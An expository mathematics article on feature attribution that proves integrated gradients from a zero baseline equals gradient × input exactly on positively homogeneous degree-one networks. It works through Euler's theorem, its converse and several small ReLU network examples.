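# When integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient times input: homogeneous networks and Euler's theorem

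## Two ways to attribute an output, and what homogeneity means

In machine-learning interpretability, feature attribution divides one output of a model among its inputs. For a photograph that a classifier scores highly as "fireboat", an attribution method calculates each pixel's share of the score. Gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG) are two such methods. Both use the gradient, the list of the output's partial derivatives with respect to the inputs. Gradient × input evaluates it only at the input itself, while IG averages it along a straight line that ends at the input. The two methods disagree on most networks, but they agree exactly on networks that are positively homogeneous of degree one, provided the line starts at zero.

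A network usually has many outputs, so the user has to pick one to attribute. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) attributes the value of a single target neuron, usually the one for the correct class. This value is a single number F(x) that depends on the input features x = (x₁, …, xₙ). An attribution for F at x is a list of n numbers, one per feature.

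The choice of output affects the attributions. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a final softmax or sigmoid converts the logits into probabilities. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) uses a small example to show why the logit is the better target. Let the logit be x₁ + x₂ and pass it through a sigmoid. With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the paper's own method, DeepLIFT, credits x₁ with 0.5 of the probability. If x₂ also rises to 100, the credit of x₁ halves to 0.25, although x₁ still adds 100 to the logit. Attributing the logit instead gives x₁ a credit of 100 in both cases. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) likewise applies IG to a logit, to avoid the flat gradients that the sigmoid produces. From here on, F is a logit unless stated otherwise.

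### The two formulas

Both methods generalise a habit from linear models. To see why a linear model gave a certain score, practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, and the products add up to the score less the intercept. A deep network has no single coefficient per feature, but it has a gradient, which coincides with the coefficients when the model is linear. Gradient × input puts the gradient in their place. It gives feature i the number

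xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x),

where ∂ᵢF is the partial derivative of F with respect to xᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues read this product as a first-order Taylor estimate of what would happen if the input went to zero. Near x, F behaves roughly like its tangent plane, so F(0) ≈ F(x) − Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x), and the attributions together estimate F(x) − F(0). The estimate is exact when F is affine (linear plus a constant). For anything else the tangent plane at x may be a poor guide to what F does all the way back at the origin.

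Integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It needs a second input, the baseline x′, which stands for the absence of whatever the features carry. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average of the partial derivative along that line. With the zero baseline, x′ = 0, the formula simplifies to xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αx) dα. For an image, the integral averages the gradient over dimmed copies, from black to full brightness.

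Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding vector. Zero is also the default baseline in the attribution library Captum, according to its *Integrated Gradients* page. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on molecular graphs, uses a zero baseline because all 14 of its networks predict "no pattern" on an all-zero input. But a zero input is not always neutral. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed a black image to the object detector DETR, and it still returned bounding boxes and class scores. They keep the black image as the baseline and measure other outputs relative to the detector's output for it.

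With a zero baseline, IG also gives zero attribution to any feature whose value is zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ vanishes. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no credit however much they help the network recognise it. Gradient × input also gives these pixels zero, because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.

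### The axioms, and a proof of completeness

It is hard to test an attribution method by experiment, since a strange result may come from the method or from the network. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method ought to have:

- Sensitivity(a): if input and baseline differ in one feature only and F differs between them, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
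- Sensitivity(b): a feature on which F does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for aF₁ + bF₂ are a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

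IG satisfies all six axioms. Gradient × input fails two of them, sensitivity(a) and completeness, according to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021).

Completeness is the axiom that matters most for what follows, and its proof takes three lines. Watch F along the path by defining g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), a function of one variable with g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

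g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂ᵢF(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns each term on the right into IGᵢ(x). The left side becomes g(1) − g(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

The proof needs some care about smoothness. A network built from ReLUs (the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) has kinks where the gradient jumps. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. Taken literally that is too weak. The Cantor function climbs continuously from 0 to 1 with derivative zero at almost every point, so IG would give it nothing to attribute. ReLU networks are better behaved, because F is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the path. The theorem applies on each piece and the intermediate values cancel in the sum. (A path that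 runs along a kink, rather than through it, needs a convention for the gradient there.)

For IG, completeness also implies sensitivity(a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this depends on a fact the 2017 paper doesn't mention, which is that features equal to their baseline values get zero attribution. The single feature that differs must therefore receive the whole change in output. They also found an error in Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance together. The claim relies on a theorem that covers only functions that never decrease and attributions that are never negative, and neither restriction holds for networks. Lundstrom and colleagues read the claim as being about paths on which no feature reverses direction,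 give a counterexample, and repair the claim by adding an axiom. The error doesn't affect completeness, but it makes the case for IG as the unique right answer weaker than the 2017 paper suggested.

### Why one gradient can fail

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate IG with a network of one input and one ReLU,

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, the whole change must be attributed to it. But the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0. IG instead averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

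This failure, called saturation, also occurs in full-scale networks. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the inventors of IG on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, examines an Inception image classifier that gave a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the right label. The gradient × input attributions summed to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Dimming the photograph step by step showed that nearly all of the rise in probability happens below about a fifth of full brightness, so the probability is nearly flat at the original image and its gradient there is small. Some of that flatness presumably comes from the softmax, since the post attributes the probability and not the logit, but the one-ReLU example saturates without a softmax.

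### What the integral costs

Nobody solves the integral by hand for a real network. In practice one replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂ᵢF(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k = 1, …, m.

With one step (m = 1) and a zero baseline (x′ = 0), the sum that approximates integrated gradients is gradient × input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes. On the saturating function at x = 2, the sum gives 0 with one step, 0.8 with five and 0.96 with twenty-five. The exact value is 1.

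Each step requires one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Some calculations need many more gradients. The final calculation in *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to a language model with 128 different reference inputs, used 512 steps for most references and 2,048 for five of them, or 73,216 gradient evaluations in all. Batching the steps reduces the waiting time, but more steps still take longer. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which tests IG inside a detector of adversarial text, going from 10 steps to 100 raised the time per sample from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds. The added time matters most when attribution is part of training, because it recurs at every update. Hesse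 and colleagues cite earlier work that reported a thirty-fold increase in training time from using IG in this way.

Completeness provides a check on the approximation. The attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′), and a large gap between their actual sum and this difference shows that m is too small. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) treats this gap as an error to monitor. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate, because errors in different features can cancel.

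### Positive homogeneity

A function F is positively homogeneous of degree k if

F(αx) = αᵏ F(x) for every input x and every positive number α.

If a function F is positively homogeneous of degree k, scaling all its inputs by a positive α multiplies its output by αᵏ. The absolute value |x| has degree 1, because |αx| = α|x| for positive α. This equality fails for negative α, which is why the property is called "positively" homogeneous. The product x₁x₂ has degree 2, so doubling both factors quadruples the product. The affine function F(x) = 3x + 1 is not homogeneous of any degree. At x = 0, the definition gives F(0) = αᵏF(0) for every positive α, so F(0) must be 0 unless k = 0, but here F(0) = 1. Degree 0 is also impossible, because F would have to stay constant as x scales up, and 3x + 1 changes with x.

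The saturating function also isn't homogeneous, though this is less obvious because it is zero at x = 0. Doubling x from ½ to 1 doubles the output, but doubling it again changes nothing. A class probability can't be positively homogeneous of positive degree unless it is zero everywhere, because scaling up the input would push it past 1. This is another reason to attribute the logit.

ReLU itself has degree 1, since max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for positive α, and networks can inherit the property. The running example from here on, network A, has two inputs and two ReLUs:

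F(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), at the input x = (3, 1).

The first ReLU receives 4 and the second receives 1, so F = 8 − 1 = 7. Both ReLUs are on, so near this input F is 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − 2x₂) = x₁ + 4x₂, and the gradient is (1, 4). Network A has no biases (constants added inside a layer), and it is positively homogeneous of degree 1. Doubling the input to (6, 2) doubles the output to 16 − 2 = 14.

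In the literature on training, "homogeneous" refers to a different property. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network homogeneous when multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by cᴸ, with the input held fixed. For fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases, L is the number of layers. Network A has two layers, so doubling all its weights multiplies its output at (3, 1) by 2², from 7 to 28, whereas doubling the input only doubles the output.

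Homogeneity in the parameters does not imply homogeneity in the input, or vice versa. The function w₂ ReLU(w₁x + b) is homogeneous of degree 2 in its parameters w₁, w₂ and b, but with b = −1 and both weights equal to 1 it becomes ReLU(x − 1), which is not homogeneous in x. Conversely, x + w ReLU(x) is homogeneous of degree 1 in x but is not homogeneous in w, because the first term does not depend on w. Attribution varies the input while holding the parameters fixed, so from here on "homogeneous" and "degree" refer to the input.

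At (3, 1), gradient × input gives network A's two inputs the attributions 3 and 4. They sum to 7, which equals F(x) − F(0), the total that IG attributions from a zero baseline must have by completeness. On the saturating function, gradient × input accounted for none of the output. Even when the totals match, the two methods can divide the total differently among the features, so we still need to know when the gradient at x gives each feature the same attribution as the integral.

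## Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions

On network A the gradient × input attributions sum to the output at (3, 1), and they do so at almost every other input too. The reason is a theorem of Leonhard Euler. Suppose F is positively homogeneous of degree k and differentiable at x. Then

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) = k F(x).

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient × input attributions. It is also the rate at which F changes as all the features grow in proportion, which moves the input outwards along the ray from the origin through x, so it is called the radial derivative. If F has degree k, scaling up every feature by 1 per cent scales up the output by about k per cent.

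For network A at (3, 1), the identity is 3·1 + 1·4 = 7. The product x₁x₂ has degree 2. Its gradient there is (1, 3), so the radial derivative is 3·1 + 1·3 = 6, twice the output of 3. The ratio x₁/x₂ has degree 0 because the scaling cancels. Its gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −3), so the radial derivative is 3 − 3 = 0, even though the output is 3.

### The proof, and Euler's own version

The usual proof, which Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, sets out in a few lines, starts from the definition of homogeneity,

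F(αx) = αᵏ F(x).

Hold x fixed and let α vary, so that both sides are functions of the single number α. On the right, F(x) is a constant, and the derivative of αᵏF(x) is kαᵏ⁻¹F(x). On the left, a small increase in α moves every feature at once, feature i at the rate xᵢ. By the chain rule, each feature contributes its rate of movement times the partial derivative at the current point αx, and the contributions add up. The two derivatives must be equal:

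Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(αx) = kαᵏ⁻¹ F(x).

At α = 1 this is Euler's identity.

The left-hand side is the slope g′(α) from the completeness proof for IG, with a zero baseline. Homogeneity determines F along the whole ray from its value at x, so we need the slope at only one point and don't have to integrate.

Euler, in *Institutionum Calculi Differentialis*, published in 1755, argues differently. He takes a function V of two variables x and y, homogeneous of degree n, and substitutes y = tx. Every term of V then contains the factor xⁿ, so V = xⁿT, where T depends on t alone. Next he writes the differential of V in two ways. With P and Q for the partial derivatives, dV = P dx + Q dy, and since dy = t dx + x dt, the coefficient of dx is P + Qt. Differentiating xⁿT directly gives dx the coefficient nxⁿ⁻¹T, which equals nV/x. Equating the two and multiplying by x leaves Px + Qy = nV. (Fontaine des Bertins found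 the relation independently of Euler and Clairaut, according to MacTutor's *Fontaine des Bertins*, a biography in an archive of the history of mathematics.)

Euler restated the result as a substitution rule. Replacing dx with x and dy with y in the differential of a homogeneous function gives the function multiplied by its degree. His first example is √(x² + y²), which has degree 1. Its differential is (x dx + y dy)/√(x² + y²), and the substitution turns this into (x² + y²)/√(x² + y²), which equals the original function. Gradient × input makes the same substitution, using the whole input in place of a small displacement. For a function of degree 1, the resulting Taylor estimate is exact.

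### The degree of the derivatives

Differentiating the same equation in xᵢ instead of α gives a second fact, and the comparison with IG will depend on it. Now α stays fixed. If xᵢ increases by a small amount ε, the i-th feature of αx increases by αε, so the left side changes α times as fast as ∂ᵢF(αx) alone would suggest:

α ∂ᵢF(αx) = αᵏ ∂ᵢF(x).

Dividing by α gives

∂ᵢF(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ ∂ᵢF(x).

Each partial derivative of a function of degree k is therefore homogeneous of degree k − 1. Differentiating Euler's identity gives the same result but requires second derivatives. Border (2000) gives both proofs in *Euler's Theorem for Homogeneous Functions*. The proof without second derivatives compares difference quotients at x and αx, and shows that F is differentiable at αx exactly when it is differentiable at x. Hesse and colleagues cite Border's corollary in their proof about IG.

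When k = 1, the factor αᵏ⁻¹ is 1, so the gradient is the same at every point of the ray from the origin through x. Network A has the gradient (1, 4) at (3, 1), (6, 2) and (0.03, 0.01). The gradient can differ between rays. At (1, 3), the first ReLU receives 4 and the second receives −5, so the second outputs 0. Near this point F = 2(x₁ + x₂), and the gradient is (2, 2). The attributions at (1, 3) are 2 and 6, which sum to the output, 8.

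Gowda, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions*, work with a function that illustrates this. A search system stores a list of vectors and, for each query x, looks for the one with the largest inner product with x. That largest inner product is a degree-one function of the query, and its gradient is the stored vector that attains it. Doubling the query doubles all the inner products, so the same vector still has the largest one and the gradient doesn't change. Turning the query far enough gives a different vector the largest inner product, and the gradient jumps to that vector. Gowda and colleagues also use Euler's identity in reverse. Their network outputs a gradient, from which they recover the function's value as (1/k) Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) without training a second network.

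A constant gradient also means that the gradient × input attributions scale with the input. Doubling network A's input from (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles its attributions from (3, 4) to (6, 8). Hesse and colleagues propose this as a further axiom for attribution methods, requiring that scaling the input and baseline together scale the attributions by the same factor. They argue that an explanation should let us predict how a model responds to a change in its input. The axiom seems reasonable for a network whose output scales in the same way, but harder to justify for one whose output saturates.

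For degrees other than 1, the gradient changes along the ray, but only in length. Every partial derivative is multiplied by the same factor αᵏ⁻¹, so, as Border notes, their ratios stay fixed wherever the denominators aren't zero. Each feature's share of the gradient × input total is therefore the same all along the ray, whatever the degree.

### The converse

Euler's identity also implies homogeneity, so the two are equivalent. Suppose F is differentiable away from the origin and satisfies Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) = kF(x) at every non-zero x. Pick one such x and follow F along its ray by setting h(α) = F(αx) for α > 0. By the chain rule h′(α) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(αx). The identity holds at the point αx too, where it becomes Σᵢ αxᵢ ∂ᵢF(αx) = kF(αx). In terms of h, this is the differential equation

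α h′(α) = k h(α).

The derivative of α⁻ᵏ h(α) is α⁻ᵏ⁻¹ (α h′(α) − k h(α)), which is zero by the differential equation. So α⁻ᵏ h(α) is constant, and it equals F(x) at α = 1. Therefore h(α) = αᵏF(x), which means F(αx) = αᵏF(x).

Osborne solves the equation in this way. Border instead studies the difference F(αx) − αᵏF(x), which satisfies the same equation and is zero at α = 1. He then uses the fact that such an equation has only one solution with a given starting value. PlanetMath's *converse of Euler's homogeneous function theorem* (2013) also integrates along the ray. The textbook method of separating the variables, h′/h = k/α, risks dividing by zero, since a logit can easily be zero. Multiplying by α⁻ᵏ avoids this problem.

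The argument treats each ray separately and doesn't relate the values of F on different rays, so homogeneity is a much weaker condition than linearity. With a single feature there are two rays, and a degree-one function is ax for positive x and bx for negative x, with any a and b (ReLU has a = 1 and b = 0). With more features, we can choose any values on the unit sphere and extend them in proportion to ‖x‖. Gowda and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this to a trained network g by replacing it with ‖x‖ g(x/‖x‖), which has degree 1 for any g.

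### Smoothness, and the trouble at the origin

Sources state the theorem under different conditions. The University of Copenhagen's *homogeneous functions*, an appendix to a set of economics lecture notes, assumes continuous partial derivatives. Osborne assumes only that F is differentiable on an open cone (a cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points). Border assumes that F is continuous where all coordinates are nonnegative and differentiable where they are all positive, and notes that the proof works on any open domain.

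For homogeneity to imply the identity at x, F only has to be differentiable at x. The existence of the partial derivatives isn't enough in general, because the chain rule can fail. The converse requires F to be differentiable and to satisfy the identity at every point of the ray through x. Neither direction requires a continuous gradient. The theorem also has versions for functions with kinks. *Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network* (2023) has one in which the identity holds at almost every point, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that the theorem extends to ReLU networks.

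None of these conditions can safely include the origin, because a degree-one function that is differentiable at 0 is linear. In the definition that the University of Toronto's *Differentiation of Real-valued Functions* uses, F is differentiable at 0 if some linear function m·h approximates F(h) − F(0) with an error that shrinks faster than h does. Let F have degree 1, so that F(0) = 0, and approach the origin along a ray by taking h = αx with α small and positive. Then F(αx) = αF(x), and the error is

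F(αx) − m·(αx) = α (F(x) − m·x).

This is proportional to α. It can shrink faster than α only if F(x) − m·x is zero. Since x was arbitrary, F(x) = m·x everywhere.

Network A isn't linear, so it must have a kink at the origin. At the input (t, 0), its output is 2t − t = t when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so the slope along the first axis is 1 on one side of the origin and 0 on the other. Border (2019), in *Differentiability*, shows that the one-sided derivative of any function at a point, where it exists, is a degree-one function of the direction v. For a degree-one function F, the one-sided derivative at the origin in the direction v is F(v).

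### Completeness of gradient × input

With a zero baseline and F(0) = 0, completeness of gradient × input is the equation

Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) = F(x),

which is Euler's identity with k = 1. The theorem and its converse together give an equivalence. Let F be continuously differentiable everywhere except perhaps at the origin, with F(0) = 0. Then gradient × input is complete at every non-zero input exactly when F is positively homogeneous of degree one. If F(0) is not zero, apply the same argument to F(x) − F(0): gradient × input is complete everywhere exactly when F is a degree-one function plus a constant.

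The attribution literature mostly uses the forward half. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) for ReLU networks without biases, and they derive it from the scaling property. (Their own use of the word "completeness" is looser. They ask only that some function recover the output from the attributions and the input, and the function need not be a sum.)

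Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put the same half to another use. They wanted to explain why networks that resist adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that flip its classification, tend to have gradients that look like the image. Take a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of F. If F were linear around x, the distance from x to the decision boundary would be |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖. When F has degree 1, Euler's identity lets us replace F(x) with Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x), and the distance becomes

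|Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖,

which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. For inputs of a given length, a larger distance means a gradient better aligned with the image. On network A at (3, 1) both formulas give 7/√17, or about 1.70. For several classes Etmann and colleagues apply the result to the difference between two logits, which also has degree 1 if each logit does.

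The converse requires completeness to hold at every input, so a numerical check at some inputs can't establish that a function is homogeneous of degree one. Completeness can hold at those inputs by accident. For example, x² − x³ isn't homogeneous, but at x = ½ its value is ⅛ and its slope is ¼, so gradient × input gives ½ × ¼ = ⅛, which matches the function's value. For the saturating function, completeness holds at every input below 1 but fails at every input above 1, so a practitioner who tested only small inputs would miss the failure.

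Among networks that are differentiable everywhere, such as those built from smooth activation functions like tanh, gradient × input is complete at every input only for the affine ones. If it is complete at every input, then F(x) − F(0) has degree one, by the converse of Euler's theorem. A degree-one function that is differentiable at the origin is linear, so F is affine.

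## Why one gradient is enough at degree one

By Euler's identity, gradient × input and IG from a zero baseline have the same total on a degree-one network. They also agree on every feature, because the gradient of a degree-one function stays the same along each ray from the origin. The proof of this feature-by-feature agreement doesn't use Euler's identity.

With x′ = 0, the IG formula is

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(αx) dα.

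The integrand is the partial derivative at αx, a scaled-down copy of the input. Since F has degree one, ∂ᵢF(αx) = ∂ᵢF(x) for every positive α. The average of a constant is that constant, so

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x),

which is gradient × input. This reasoning fails only at α = 0, because a nonlinear degree-one function has no gradient at the origin, but a single point doesn't change an integral. Hesse and colleagues handle it by integrating from a small positive number up to 1 and letting that number go to zero.

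For network A, the path from the origin to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). The input to the first ReLU is 4α and the input to the second is α, so both are on and the gradient is (1, 4) at every point after the origin. IG therefore attributes 3 × 1 = 3 to the first feature and 1 × 4 = 4 to the second, the same as gradient × input.

The sum that approximates the integral is also exact for any number of steps, as long as it doesn't sample the origin. Sampling at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 gives (3, 4) even with m = 1. Sampling at α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 gives (2.7, 3.6) instead, because the first of the ten samples is at the origin and contributes nothing. Deep-learning software generally assigns ReLU a slope of zero at zero, so the gradient there is (0, 0).

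### The total and its division

The gradient × input attributions sum to the radial derivative, which depends only on the values of F along one ray. Each feature's share of that sum depends on its own partial derivative, which generally requires values of F off the ray. So even if F scales in proportion to the input along a ray, integrated gradients and gradient × input can divide the same total differently there.

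Srinivas and Fleuret give a function with this behaviour, though for another purpose. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. On the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂ = t, both formulas give 4t, so the function scales there as if it had degree one. At (2, 2) the gradient is (3, 1), so gradient × input gives (6, 2), which sums to the output, 8. Along the IG path, the gradient is (1, 3) for the first half and (3, 1) for the second, so it averages (2, 2) and IG gives (4, 4). Both methods are complete at this input, but their attributions differ for both features. If the function had also scaled with degree one on the neighbouring rays, its gradient couldn't have changed along the diagonal.

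Srinivas and Fleuret criticise IG using a function whose gradient is (3, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4). IG gives attributions of (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4), so the more important feature changes from the second to the first. This can't happen on a degree-one network, because moving outwards along a ray from the origin multiplies all the attributions by the same factor.

They also prove that, for piecewise-linear functions of n features in general, no list of n numbers can both depend only on the linear piece that contains x and, together with x, determine the output. They explain that a linear model with n features has n coefficients and an intercept, and n numbers can't summarise all n + 1 parameters. A ReLU network without biases has no intercept on any of its pieces, so its gradient meets both requirements.

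### The converse

The equality also requires the network to be homogeneous, up to an added constant. Adding 5 to network A's output doesn't change its gradient, so both methods still give (3, 4) at (3, 1). These attributions sum to 7, which is the new output of 12 minus the output of 5 at zero. The equality therefore implies only that F − F(0) is homogeneous of degree one.

Let F be continuous everywhere and continuously differentiable except perhaps at the origin, and suppose that IG from zero equals gradient × input at every input. Pick a non-zero x and write φᵢ(t) = ∂ᵢF(tx) for the partial derivative at the point tx on its ray. At the input tx, both methods multiply by the feature value txᵢ. Gradient × input multiplies it by φᵢ(t), and IG multiplies it by the average of φᵢ between 0 and t. If xᵢ isn't zero we can cancel the feature value, which leaves

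(1/t) ∫₀ᵗ φᵢ(s) ds = φᵢ(t).

So the partial derivative φᵢ(t) at each point of the ray equals its average up to that point. Multiplying both sides by t and differentiating gives φᵢ(t) = φᵢ(t) + tφᵢ′(t), so φᵢ′(t) = 0 and φᵢ is constant.

A feature with xᵢ = 0 gets zero from both methods, and the equality gives no information about its partial derivative. The proof doesn't need any. The slope of F along the ray is Σᵢ xᵢφᵢ(t), where the features with xᵢ = 0 contribute nothing and every other term is constant. Hence

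F(tx) − F(0) = t (F(x) − F(0)),

and since this holds on every ray, F − F(0) has degree one.

The gradient of a ReLU network can jump, so φᵢ may not be continuous, but the same idea works. The gradient is constant between jumps, so up to the first jump on a ray from zero it equals its running average. Just past that jump, the gradient has changed but the average has barely moved, so the two methods give different attributions to any non-zero feature whose partial derivative jumped. For example, the saturating function has a gradient of 0 at x = 1.01, but its average slope is still 0.99.

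Completeness gives a shorter proof of the converse. IG is complete, so if gradient × input equals IG at every input, then gradient × input is also complete at every input. By the converse of Euler's theorem, F − F(0) is then homogeneous of degree one. It also follows that if gradient × input is complete at every input, it equals IG at every input. Completeness along a single ray isn't enough, and Srinivas and Fleuret's function is a counterexample.

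### From linear models to homogeneous ones

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller, decomposes a network's output by a Taylor expansion around a root point, an input where the output is zero. For a ReLU network without biases, the tutorial uses εx as the root point, with ε going to zero. This point lies on the same linear piece as x, so the expansion has no higher-order terms, and each feature's attribution is exactly its value times its partial derivative. The equality between IG and gradient times input relies on the same fact, that the gradient at εx equals the gradient at x.

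Ancona and colleagues proved an equality that includes IG itself, but only for models that are linear or that behave linearly on the inputs of a particular task. For these models, gradient × input, IG, DeepLIFT, ε-LRP and occlusion all give the same attributions. IG equals gradient × input because the gradient is the same everywhere, so it comes out of the integral. ε-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the output falls. Ancona and colleagues found a nearly linear case in a shallow network for classifying the sentiment of reviews, where each word contributed to the score more or less independently of its context.

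The proof needs the gradient to be constant only along the ray from zero through the input, because IG from zero uses no other gradients. Two other results in the same paper come close to the general statement. When all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals gradient × input. When the network also has no biases, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input, measured from the baseline. If the baseline value is zero, this ratio is ReLU(z)/z, which, like the slope, is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z.

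Ancona and colleagues report that DeepLIFT usually approximates IG well. On ReLU networks without biases the approximation is exact, because both methods equal gradient × input. Occlusion still gives different attributions. On network A, zeroing the first feature lowers the output from 7 to 2 and zeroing the second lowers it from 7 to 3, so occlusion gives (5, 4), which sums to 9 rather than to the output of 7.

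Srinivas and Fleuret's 2019 identity for ReLU networks without biases covers only the sum of the attributions over all features. In 2021 Hesse and colleagues proved the result for each feature (Proposition 3.2). They assume positive homogeneity of any degree k ≥ 1 and show that IG from zero equals gradient × input divided by k, so the two are equal when k = 1. They credit Ancona and colleagues with the linear case.

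"Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks" aims to make attribution faster. It calls a network "efficiently axiomatically attributable" with respect to a baseline if IG from that baseline has a closed form that takes one forward and one backward pass. Every differentiable network meets this definition when the baseline is the input itself, because all the attributions are then zero, so the definition is useful only with an informative baseline. For degree-one networks, the paper renames gradient × input "X-Gradient", keeping the formula but using the new name only where the guarantees hold.

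*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still gives the older, narrower condition that gradient × input is complete "only if linear". This is right for networks that are differentiable everywhere, if "linear" includes affine functions, but network A, a ReLU network, is a counterexample. The survey also describes gradient × input on ReLU networks without biases as the one-step approximation of IG from zero, but on these networks one step gives the exact integral.

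### The axioms that gradient × input inherits

On degree-one networks, gradient × input equals IG with a zero baseline, so it has all the same properties. Hesse and colleagues conclude that gradient × input satisfies all six axioms in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper on these networks. Homogeneity adds the two that gradient × input lacks in general, completeness and sensitivity(a).

Completeness implies sensitivity(a) for gradient times input, as it does for IG, because both methods assign zero to every feature whose value is zero. The saturation that breaks the axiom can't occur in this class, because a degree-one function's slope along a ray from the origin is zero only if its output is zero too.

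Linearity is useful for the difference between two logits, which measures how much higher the network scores one class than another. Subtracting one logit's attributions from the other's gives the attributions for this difference, and they still equal IG.

### What the zero baseline does

The formula for gradient × input contains no baseline, but Ancona and colleagues interpret the method as implicitly using zero. For degree-one networks this interpretation is exact, because gradient × input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Zero is also a more defensible baseline for these networks than for most, because a zero input makes all the logits zero and the softmax then gives every class the same probability.

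A baseline elsewhere on the input's ray changes only the scale. Let x′ = βx with β ≥ 0. The path stays on the ray, the gradient stays constant, and the difference x − x′ is (1 − β)x, so

IGᵢ(x) = (1 − β) xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x).

With β = ½, network A's attributions are (1.5, 2), which sum to 7 − 3.5. Using the same image at half brightness as the baseline therefore halves every attribution and leaves each feature's share unchanged. A negative β puts the baseline on the opposite ray, where the gradient may differ. For network A with β = −1, the baseline is (−3, −1), and both ReLUs are off until the path reaches the origin. IG then gives (3, 4), but the formula would give (6, 8).

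If the baseline lies off the ray, homogeneity no longer determines the gradient along the path. Take x′ = (0, 2) for network A. The path to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, 2 − α). The first ReLU receives 2 + 2α and is always on, but the second receives 5α − 4 and turns on only at α = 0.8. The gradient is (2, 2) before that and (1, 4) afterwards, so its average is

0.8 × (2, 2) + 0.2 × (1, 4) = (1.8, 2.4).

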